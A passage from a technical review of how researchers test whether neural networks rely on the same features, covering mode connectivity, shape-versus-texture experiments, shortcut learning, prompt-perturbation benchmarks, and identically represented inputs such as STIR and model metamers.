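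For each pair of networks doing the same task, the researchers measured the loss at steps of one tenth along the straight line between their weights, using 512 random examples. They then calculated the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line, not only between its ends. They used these gaps as distances to sort each task's networks into two clusters. The clustering did not use the diagnostic tests, whose examples were chosen to expose shortcuts or to differ from the training data.

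| Task and score | Ordinary test: larger cluster | Ordinary test: smaller cluster | Diagnostic test: larger cluster | Diagnostic test: smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The inference results are the most convincing. The diagnostic pairs for this task resemble the one about the doctor and the lawyer, so a network that ignores word order gets them wrong. The 12 networks in the smaller cluster got nearly all of them wrong, although their ordinary accuracy was only half a percentage point below the larger cluster's.

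The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. For duplicate questions, the clusters differed more clearly on the ordinary test than on the diagnostic one, relative to the spread within the larger cluster, so they may partly reflect how well the networks perform overall. For grammaticality, the smaller cluster contained only one network. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining.

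Even for inference, linearly connected networks do not necessarily share the same invariances. The clusters indicate a broad difference in strategy, but diagnostic accuracy still had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points within the larger cluster. Networks with low barriers between them therefore differed considerably in how they responded to word order.

Renumbering the neurons probably would not remove these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues tried an alignment method, the best match it found left the neurons in their existing order, as one might expect of networks that start from the same pretrained weights. They acknowledge that the method might have missed a better permutation. They also found that the ordinary distance between two networks' weights predicted diagnostic performance well, so the barriers may not matter most. As with the planted cues, curved paths of nearly constant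 loss joined networks with different strategies, and networks along these paths performed poorly on the diagnostic test.

### Networks with the same training and different seeds

Conjecture 1 would be false if networks that share all their invariances still had barriers between them after allowing for every architectural symmetry. Networks trained in the same way from different seeds are natural candidates for this test. Many of them probably share their invariances, though the BERT copies show that some don't.

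Work on connecting independently trained networks began with permutations, which renumber a network's neurons. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a suitable permutation would make such networks linearly connected. Ainsworth and colleagues supported this in 2022 with Git Re-Basin, a set of algorithms for finding these permutations. However, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that the demonstration worked only for networks that used layer normalisation, a way of rescaling activations, and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual.

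Jordan and others later extended the result to other kinds of normalisation. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), they found that the activations of an averaged network can vary too little even after alignment, and they corrected this by rescaling the activations. Averaging can therefore cause a barrier by reducing this variation, even if both networks use the same attributes.

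Width also makes a large difference. Kiss and colleagues trained ResNet-20 image classifiers of several widths on CIFAR-10 and found that barriers remained large after permutation at normal and double width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that, even without permutation, widening networks steadily improves the averaged network until it matches the originals.

This would be consistent with Conjecture 1 if narrow networks from different seeds had different invariances and wide ones did not. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the errors of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks gave little sign that networks from different seeds relied on different attributes. However, Jordan's networks had a different design, and Kiss and colleagues measured accuracy rather than invariances. Their narrow networks are good candidates for counterexamples to the conjecture, but confirming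 this would require testing how the networks respond to altered pictures.

The alignment method may also have failed to find a suitable symmetry. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is a serious possibility for transformers. Every layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Once the normalisation layers are suitably rewritten, one can rotate this vector throughout the network and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads it, without changing any output. Such rotations can mix the vector's coordinates, which permutations only reorder.

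Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers and small language models similar to GPT-2 from different seeds. They then trained the alignment to minimise the loss near the middle of the path. The barriers on test data were as follows.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
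| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The alignment leaves each network's outputs unchanged, so it cannot have removed the barriers by making the networks behave more alike. Anyone who had tried only permutations would still have seen a barrier between the vision transformers and might have taken it as evidence that they were dissimilar. Other symmetries seem to matter more for transformers than Lubana and colleagues had expected. They had expected little effect because training reaches only a tiny fraction of the solutions that these symmetries generate. The remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models could be due to different invariances, another symmetry or an imperfect search.

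Later work mostly finds more connections as researchers account for more symmetries. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity between networks that send each input to a few specialised subnetworks, once the subnetworks of one model are matched to those of the other. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which linear connections typically fail in the raw weights but often appear after accounting for symmetries.

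Conjecture 1 allows only for exact, architectural symmetries, which may not be enough. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which fixed weights or missing connections make the neurons formally distinguishable. Two neurons in such a network can still be interchangeable on the inputs it actually receives. For example, a neuron with no connection to one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. Exchanging the roles of such neurons is an approximate symmetry, because it leaves the outputs on real data nearly the same but would change them on other inputs.

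If two networks share their invariances but differ by an approximate symmetry, there could be a barrier between them that no exact symmetry removes, which would contradict the conjecture. Allowing approximate symmetries too could resolve the contradiction, but the more ways of changing the weights we allow, the less we learn about the original networks from connecting them. A fair test would fix the allowed changes in advance and measure both barriers and invariances on the same pairs of networks.

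## Testing reliance on features in natural images and text

Measuring a network's invariances is harder with ordinary photographs and sentences than with planted cues. Their latent variables are unknown, so a transformation can only approximate a unit intervention, which overwrites one variable and leaves the rest alone. For example, randomising the background of a real photograph usually means cutting out the object and pasting it onto another picture, which may leave a visible edge and mismatched lighting.

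If a prediction changes, the network is sensitive to the transformation, but the transformation may have altered more than the intended feature. If the prediction stays the same, the network can make it without that picture's original background. The network may still use backgrounds in other pictures, or several redundant features may have outweighed the altered one, as in the majority-vote example. The transformation may also have left the feature largely intact.

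These limits matter in the long dispute over whether image classifiers use shape or texture, because researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of network by transforming the images differently.

### Pictures in which shape and texture disagree

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) challenged most researchers' assumption that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, recognise objects by their shape. They tested CNNs on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" pictures from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The source pictures came from 16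 categories, and all four CNNs in the experiment had classified them correctly.

The researchers also tested silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but perhaps only because their training had not included drawings. Cue-conflict images are closer to natural photographs.

The resulting score, called shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. The networks' preference for texture depended on the training data. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, had a shape bias of 81%.

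Style transfer also puts the texture in the background, which may bias the results toward texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by turning the background white and gradually fading the texture back in. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. The human scores may be biased toward shape, because participants answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines.

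Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When Kim, Lee and colleagues stored networks' numbers at lower and lower precision, shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures rose, although the networks were becoming worse at recognising both shape and texture.

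Kim and colleagues built a test with cleaner pictures. It scores shape and texture separately by how highly a network ranks the correct label among all its labels. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. However, the shape pictures come from ten categories, such as clocks, and the texture pictures from ten others, such as strawberries, so the measured preference may partly reflect which categories are easier for the network to recognize.

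### Removing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one feature of a photograph at a time, instead of putting features in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the tiles. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, which they call global shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object, or local shape. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and colour by converting the pictures to grey.

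They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories, mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The table shows the accuracy of people and some of the networks as a percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
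| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Every network lost the most accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same design and similar accuracy on the original photographs (95.4% and 93.1%), but the shuffle lowered one's accuracy far more than the other's. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, had the results closest to people's.

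Shuffling also creates sharp lines where the tiles meet. To see whether these lines alone caused the losses, the researchers copied them onto the unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the networks scored as follows.

| | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling did more damage than the lines, so the lines don't explain the whole effect. But they matter a lot when comparing networks. The modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 score almost the same on shuffled pictures, which could look like a shared reliance on local shape. The lines alone badly hurt the ResNet and hardly affect ConvNeXtV2, so the two networks probably fail on shuffled pictures for partly different reasons. (The lines also interrupt some of the object's edges, so this control is imperfect.)

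The features a network relies on also vary with the images. In 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, smoothing texture hurt performance less than shuffling did, but classes such as corn and zebra depended unusually little on local shape. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The claim that CNNs rely on shape is therefore too general, even for a single network design.

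### Why conflict and suppression can disagree

Cue conflict measures which feature a network follows when two features indicate different categories, while suppression measures whether it can still classify images without one of them. The two tests can therefore rank the same two networks in opposite orders, as a hypothetical example with 16 categories shows. A texture-first network uses texture whenever it is present and shape otherwise, and can recognise every object by either. A shape-first network recognises the shape in 60% of pictures and uses texture in the rest. If neither feature is usable, it guesses.

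| Test | Texture-first network | Shape-first network |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict pictures classified by texture | 100% | 40% |
| Accuracy with texture removed | 100% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with shape removed | 100% | 100% |

The conflict pictures suggest that the texture-first network depends more on texture, but the suppression test suggests that only the shape-first network needs it. Both results are correct, so Geirhos and colleagues could be right that ResNet-50 usually follows texture when shape and texture conflict, even though Burgert and colleagues are right that it can often do without texture.

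Cue conflict is closer to a unit intervention than the other method is, because it replaces an attribute instead of removing it. The planted-cue experiments showed that this difference can be important.

Suppression also makes features hard to compare. Shuffling may hurt a network's accuracy more than smoothing because the network relies more on shape, or only because shuffling destroys more of the information in the picture. People lost 24% of their accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle and only 2% from the smoothing, which suggests that shuffling does destroy more.

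Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its fine and coarse patterns. They then calculated J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories, which is high when the categories are easy to tell apart. Their damage index is

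1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If a transformation reduces J from 2 to 1, for instance, the index is 0.5. They found that, at similar values of this index, all five CNNs kept less accuracy on blurred pictures than on geometrically distorted ones. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

The result may have reversed because Jiang and colleagues used different transformations, rather than because they matched the damage. They suppressed shape by warping the picture instead of shuffling tiles, and texture by ordinary blurring, which also softens edges. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each transformation, four of the five CNNs lost more from blurring than from warping. The damage index also depends on the chosen measurements, and a network might use information that those measurements don't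 capture.

Settling this dispute requires agreeing on what counts as removing the same amount of shape and texture. Comparing two networks is easier than comparing two features, because both networks can receive the same altered pictures. Even then, using shape may involve several abilities. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well 86 networks process the overall arrangement of an object, and found that the usual measure of shape bias did not fully explain the differences between them.

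### Several shortcuts at once

Photographs contain many features that predict the label, and a network can use several of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto real backgrounds beside a second object. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the second object each match the car's type 95% of the time.

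A ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on pictures like those in training. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, by 11.2 when only the object was wrong, and by 69.2 when both were. The last drop is more than twice the sum of the other two, so testing one feature at a time would greatly understate how much the network depends on the two together.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. Adding a similar watermark to the whole validation set lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points. All 19 networks in their main comparison became better at recognising cartons, including CLIP models that had not trained on ImageNet. The networks therefore share a sensitivity to the watermark,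 probably because of their training data. Watermarks also appear on many of the carton pictures in LAION, a collection of web images that some of the CLIP models trained on.

The researchers found that methods that make a network ignore one shortcut often increase its errors on another. One such method, group DRO, gives more weight in training to the groups of pictures with the highest loss. When group DRO was given labels only for the background, the accuracy drop from a wrong background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop from a wrong object grew from 11.3 to 26.9.

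Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to rely more on the remaining shortcut. In a simple linear model, every feature adds to the score for the correct label if it agrees with that label and subtracts from it otherwise. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 1.5 and the object 2.5. With a correct background and a wrong object, the total is

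2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1

and the prediction is right. If training removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the prediction is wrong. The object's influence hasn't changed, but the background no longer helps to outvote it.

The UrbanCars results suggest that this account is incomplete. Averaging over correct and wrong backgrounds, using the published accuracy drops and the frequency of each group, shows that a wrong object lowered accuracy by about 33 points before any intervention. The drop was about 40 points after group DRO, but only about 28 after DI, another method that also used background labels. Reliance on the object therefore increased with group DRO and decreased with DI, although both methods made errors more common when only the object was wrong.

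Alavi tested the linear model's predictions on photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst group of pictures from 66.5% to 93.4%. Training it to ignore both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

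Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs with eight redundant cues drawn onto them. Randomising one cue rarely changed a prediction. As a result, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, but measuring changes in the network's scores revealed all eight.

### Counterfactual images from generative models

Generative models can edit photographs from a written instruction, so researchers no longer need to cut out objects and paste them by hand. But the edit may damage the object or fail to change the intended feature. Alavi used one model to make such edits and others to screen them, then compared some of the accepted edits with known outlines and backgrounds.

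The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the edits changed the background from one type to the other, such as from land to water. An unchanged prediction may therefore mean only that the edit failed. For example, a network might change its prediction on 10% of the edited pictures when only 20% of the edits worked. If the failed edits never affect the prediction, the network responds to half of the successful edits, five times the measured rate.

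Automatic checks can also accept edits that damage the object. In another of Alavi's experiments, a model learned to produce edits that changed a classifier's predictions, often by painting over the object. CLIP was supposed to reject such edits but accepted 79% to 92% of them. Because these edits alter the object, a changed prediction doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the background.

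A useful control is a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the feature's category unchanged. For an image of a bird on water, the placebo could replace the water with a different stretch of water. When Alavi compared edits only with simple pixel changes, the test wrongly identified 10 of 30 placebos as shortcuts, but it identified none when the comparison was with other placebos. A placebo can reveal the effects of editing but not gaps in what the generator can produce. This limitation applies to the visual-anagram images, because their generator may produce only some of the possible arrangements of an object.

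### Changing parts of a prompt

In text, researchers can change names, numbers, order or wording that should not affect a language model's answer. Many such tests use GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 school maths problems rewritten as templates. As *LPDS* (2026) explains, each template keeps the solution steps and treats the names, numbers and other details as blanks to fill in.

Changing a name in a math problem tests invariance, because the correct answer stays the same. Changing a number usually changes the correct answer, so it tests whether the model can still carry out the same steps. A drop in accuracy might then only mean that the new arithmetic is harder.

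*MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tests maths problems in several languages, found that changing the names in a problem had little effect, but changing the numbers had a large one, especially when irrelevant information was also added. With new numbers and irrelevant information together, every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that rearranging the statements in a problem could lower accuracy by more than 30%.

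Some of the reported drops are unreliable. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the original GSM-Symbolic experiments on small models. For Phi-3-medium, the drop shrank from 6.5 points to 2.8, while for phi-2 it grew from 11.6 to 20.3. With only 100 original problems, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small drops may be due to chance.

Scoring can also make a model look more sensitive than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid scoring, which often marked correct answers as wrong because the model had phrased them differently.

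With paraphrases, it can also be unclear whether the meaning has stayed the same. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same table of gene activity and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes in two slightly different ways. For some models the two lists were nearly identical, and for others they had few genes in common, even when each prompt gave stable results on its own. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been a reasonable response to a different request. Combining many kinds of paraphrase doesn't solve this, because different kinds can have opposite effects that cancel out in the average, as *Say It Another Way* (2025) found.

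Researchers mostly use these tests to rank models by robustness, not to check whether models share sensitivities. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025), changing the prompt changed accuracy by about 3 to 4 points on average for two Phi-3.5 models, and often by more than 6 for Llama 3 70B and Aya 32B. The pattern was similar in Arabic and English. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems, but used this shared sensitivity only to estimate what drop to expect on its own benchmark. The shared drop is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the models might all have seen the original problems in training, or the new problems might have been harder.

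*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* comes closer to comparing invariance sets. It applied seven families of changes at increasing strengths to the 100 problems and produced a stability profile for each model. For example, only GPT-4o mini collapsed when irrelevant context was added. The profiles mark a stability threshold of 0.80, so one could list the families each model tolerates and compare the lists, though the result would again depend on the threshold.

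### What to report

A claim that a network relies on a feature, or that two networks rely on the same one, should come with these details:

- The transformation and its settings, including whether it removes the feature, randomises it or replaces it with a misleading value.
- The inputs, including how the researchers selected them and which categories or tasks they cover.
- The size of the effect on loss or scores as well as on predictions, with an estimate of the sampling error.
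- The effect of changing features jointly, especially those that usually occur together.
- A control for artefacts, such as a placebo edit, and a check of how many edits changed the intended feature and nothing else.

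## Letting a network choose the transformations

Researchers can only test the transformations they have thought of. Before Li and colleagues noticed the watermarks on ImageNet's carton images, nobody had a reason to test for watermarks. Researchers can instead use the first network to find which changes to test. They search for different inputs that it represents identically, then check whether the second network also represents them identically.

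### Inputs with identical representations

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned this idea into a score called STIR, short for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. Let m1(x) be the representation of an input x at a chosen layer of the first network. An identically represented input, or IRI, is any x′ for which

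‖m1(x′) − m1(x)‖ / ‖m1(x)‖ ≤ δ

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and δ is a small tolerance, since a search rarely reaches exact equality.

To find an IRI for a photograph x, Nanda and colleagues start from a picture x′ of random pixels. They calculate how each pixel affects the distance between m1(x′) and m1(x), adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat. This is gradient descent, as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. If x shows a horse, the finished picture has nearly the same representation as x, but nothing in the procedure makes it look like a horse.

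Repeating the search for a batch X of photographs gives a matching batch X′. The researchers run the second network, m2, on both batches and calculate

STIR(m2 | m1) = average of CKA(m2(X), m2(X′)) over several batches

CKA normally compares two networks' representations of the same pictures, but here it compares the second network's representations of the original pictures with its representations of the pictures the search found. A score near 1 means that the second network represents both sets similarly, so it shares the invariances that the search found in the first.

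### Direction, and other reasons for a new score

Nanda and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary CKA between two networks cannot measure shared invariance. The first is that CKA measures how well two networks' representations correspond after the best alignment, whereas invariance is about whether a single network's representation stays the same. STIR partly shares this problem because it also uses CKA, which ignores rotations. If the second network gave each found picture the exact negative of the original's representation, STIR would be 1 although every representation had changed. This is unlikely in practice, and Nanda and colleagues also report how often the two networks give the found pictures the same label, which would probably reveal such a case.

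Their second reason is that ordinary CKA uses only the representations of existing pictures. Like the pictures of cows that always stand on grass, such data cannot show what would happen if the picture changed. STIR instead runs the second network on pictures that the search has altered.

The third reason is that sharing invariances has a direction. A constant network, which gives every input the same representation, is invariant to everything, so it shares all the invariances of any other network. The other network does not share all of the constant network's invariances unless it is constant too. Ordinary CKA gives the same score in either order. (STIR cannot score a constant network, as it happens. CKA subtracts the average activation, which leaves only zeros, and the formula then divides zero by zero.)

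Direction also matters in less extreme cases. Suppose one network represents both shape and background, while another represents only shape. Any change to the input that preserves the first network's representation must preserve the shape, so it also preserves the second network's representation. But changing only the background changes the first network's representation and not the second's. In general, one network shares all of another's invariances exactly when its representation can be computed from the other's. Here, the second network's representation can be computed from the first's, but not the reverse.

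Lubana and colleagues' definition requires equal invariance sets, so it is symmetric and classes these two networks as dissimilar. Equality requires both I(θ1) ⊆ I(θ2) and I(θ2) ⊆ I(θ1), and here only one of them holds. Reporting the two conditions separately would show which network ignores more, and researchers could do this with an ordinary list of transformations. This would be particularly useful when a company updates a model and wants to know whether the new version still ignores everything the old one ignored.

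Unlike the set definition, STIR requires access to the first network's weights and a choice of layer, but not latent variables. It is also stricter, because a network may represent the background at that layer without using it in its answer.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Nanda and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training. Adversarial training alters each training picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the loss, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. The scores are averages over five runs, measured at the next-to-last layer on 1,000 training pictures. The worst-case column comes from a different search, for pictures that the second network represents as differently as possible.

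| First network (searched) | Second network (tested) | CKA | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Same label on found pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | Ordinary B | 0.967 | 0.562 | 0.064 | 34.7% |
| Ordinary B | Ordinary A | 0.967 | 0.605 | 0.085 | 52.1% |
| Adversarial A | Adversarial B | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.078 | 90.1% |
| Adversarial B | Adversarial A | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.096 | 89.1% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 | 55.5% |
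| Ordinary | Adversarial | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 | 14.0% |

The two ordinary networks have a slightly higher CKA similarity score than the two adversarially trained ones, but a much lower STIR score. They also give different labels to about half or more of the found pictures. This fits Jordan's finding that networks from different seeds differ mainly on data from another distribution, since the found pictures are very far from the training distribution.

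The last two rows show that the ordinary network shares more of the adversarially trained network's invariances than the reverse. Nanda and colleagues also added a network with a weaker form of adversarial training, and in every pair the less robust network shared more of the other's invariances. Robust networks learn to ignore small changes, whereas the search starts from noise and finds large ones. An ordinary network can represent a noise-like picture the same way as a horse, while a robust network usually represents the two quite differently.

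Networks can be similarly robust without sharing most of their invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with standard adversarial training and with two variants of it, TRADES and MART. All three had similar accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, yet STIR between networks trained by different methods was mostly around 0.5, though it was higher between TRADES and the standard method. Someone who tested only a list of small perturbations might well have judged these networks similar. The result depends on the architecture, as scores were much higher for VGG16, another image classifier.

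In ordinary networks, later layers shared fewer invariances than early ones. This comparison is harder to interpret because an early layer discards little information. A picture that matches its activations will be close to the original photograph, so almost any other network will represent the two alike. An early layer may therefore score high only because it has little invariance to share.

### How the search affects the answer

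A photograph has infinitely many IRIs, and STIR tests only those that the search happens to reach. For the worst-case column, Nanda and colleagues chose the pictures to minimise

‖m1(x′) − m1(x)‖ − ‖m2(x′) − m2(x)‖

which keeps the first network's representation in place while pushing the second's as far away as possible. Every pair then scored below 0.1, including the adversarially trained pair that had scored above 0.93. Nanda and colleagues consider this search too pessimistic for comparing models and use the plain one elsewhere.

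Counting dimensions suggests why the worst case is so bad. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), while the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons. A ReLU network is linear for small enough changes, so keeping 512 activations fixed leaves at least 2,560 independent directions in which the picture can change. The second network would have to ignore all these directions to share all the first network's invariances, and nothing in training requires that.

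Pictures that separate two networks in this way resemble the controversial stimuli of Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, who defined them by the networks' labels instead of their representations. To find an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they maximise the smallest of four numbers:

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the picture containing a 7. The score is high only if both networks are confident and they disagree. Since at least one of them must be wrong, showing the picture to people gives evidence against at least one network as a model of human vision.

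Nanda and colleagues used their own version of these stimuli to check STIR. They reasoned that if two networks share few invariances, a small change to a photograph should separate them. As expected, the average change was about 8.6 for the ordinary pair and 16 to 17 for the adversarially trained pair. The mixed pair didn't fit, because its lower STIR score, 0.405, went with the largest change, 19.3. The size of the change probably depends mostly on whether the network whose representation has to move is robust, so this check provides little evidence about STIR.

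The choice of search affects the result just as much when people replace the second network. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a picture found by the search looked more like the original photograph or the noise the search started from. With the plain search on ImageNet networks, people chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 5.3% of the time for an ordinary one. When the search also favoured smooth, natural-looking pictures, even the ordinary network's pictures took on some of the photograph's colours. When it favoured pictures that should look unlike the photograph to a person, the robust network's pictures no longer resembled it either. The researchers attribute most of the conflict between earlier studies to the choice of search, and recommend the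 plain search for comparing models.

Two networks therefore don't have a single degree of shared invariance. The same adversarially trained pair shares nearly all the invariances that one search finds and almost none that another finds, and both results are correct. A STIR score is an average over the pictures that a particular procedure tends to reach, so it is best used to compare pairs of networks tested in the same way. Both STIR and the study with people gave stable results for different random starting pictures, but the pictures found may still be unrepresentative, because a search can reliably end up in the same small part of a very large set.

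A low score is more conclusive than a high one. If the search has closely matched the first network's representation, each picture that the second network represents differently is an example of an invariance the two networks don't share. When the score is high, a different search might still find such pictures.

### Model metamers

Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they are physically different but look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces nearly the same activations at some layer as a natural one, so the term is another name for an IRI. If people ignore the same changes as the network when they recognise things, they should be able to recognise its metamers.

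Feather and colleagues made metamers for 400 photographs from 16 categories, again starting from noise. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's better than chance on three measures. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training examples. A metamer that matches closely at one layer also matches at all later ones, because each layer depends only on the layers before it. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories.

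People recognised metamers from the early layers of all ten standard image networks tested, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, and with image networks that had learned without labels. Training an image network on the repainted ImageNet pictures from the shape and texture experiments reduced its reliance on texture, but did not make its late metamers easier to recognise. Two networks could therefore differ greatly on a test of shape bias and still have equally unrecognisable metamers.

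Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, though still not as easy as photographs. But across 25 adversarially trained networks, a network's robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable its metamers were. Feather and colleagues explain that one can improve without the other because adversarial attacks exploit changes that the network responds to but people ignore, whereas metamers contain changes that people notice but the network ignores.

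The most important result for comparing networks came from testing one network's metamers on others. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks, and the metamers that were easy for networks were mostly easy for people too. Feather and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have many idiosyncratic invariances, which neither people nor other networks share, and that adversarial training removes some of them. STIR measurements support this, since two ordinary networks shared far fewer invariances than two adversarially trained ones.

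Passing the metamer test proves little on its own, because a network that copied its input would pass perfectly. Its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Uneven sampling cannot explain why people fail to recognise some metamers, but it could make one network look worse than another if the search reached the first network's idiosyncratic invariances more often.

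### Metamers of graph networks

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In Cora, one of the paper's datasets, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and each node's features record which words the paper contains. A graph network classifies each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours.

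Xu and colleagues kept the links fixed and searched for new node features that gave the same first-layer activations. For a standard graph network on Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), but 96.4% of the nodes kept their predicted label. They also derived a general version of the counting argument. If a node has d features and small changes to them can affect the activations in only r independent directions, then d − r directions of change have no effect. As this predicts, widening the hidden layer reduced the excess invariance.

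Their claims about links and about transfer between networks are less convincing. When they searched for new links instead of new features, the results had almost the same structure as the original graph, yet only about 80% of the labels matched. They suggest that the two networks they tested have no structural metamers. A failed search cannot show this, and it is false for some graphs. For example, a standard graph network gives the same activations to all nodes in a ring of six identical nodes and in two separate triangles of those nodes, because every node has two identical neighbours in both graphs.

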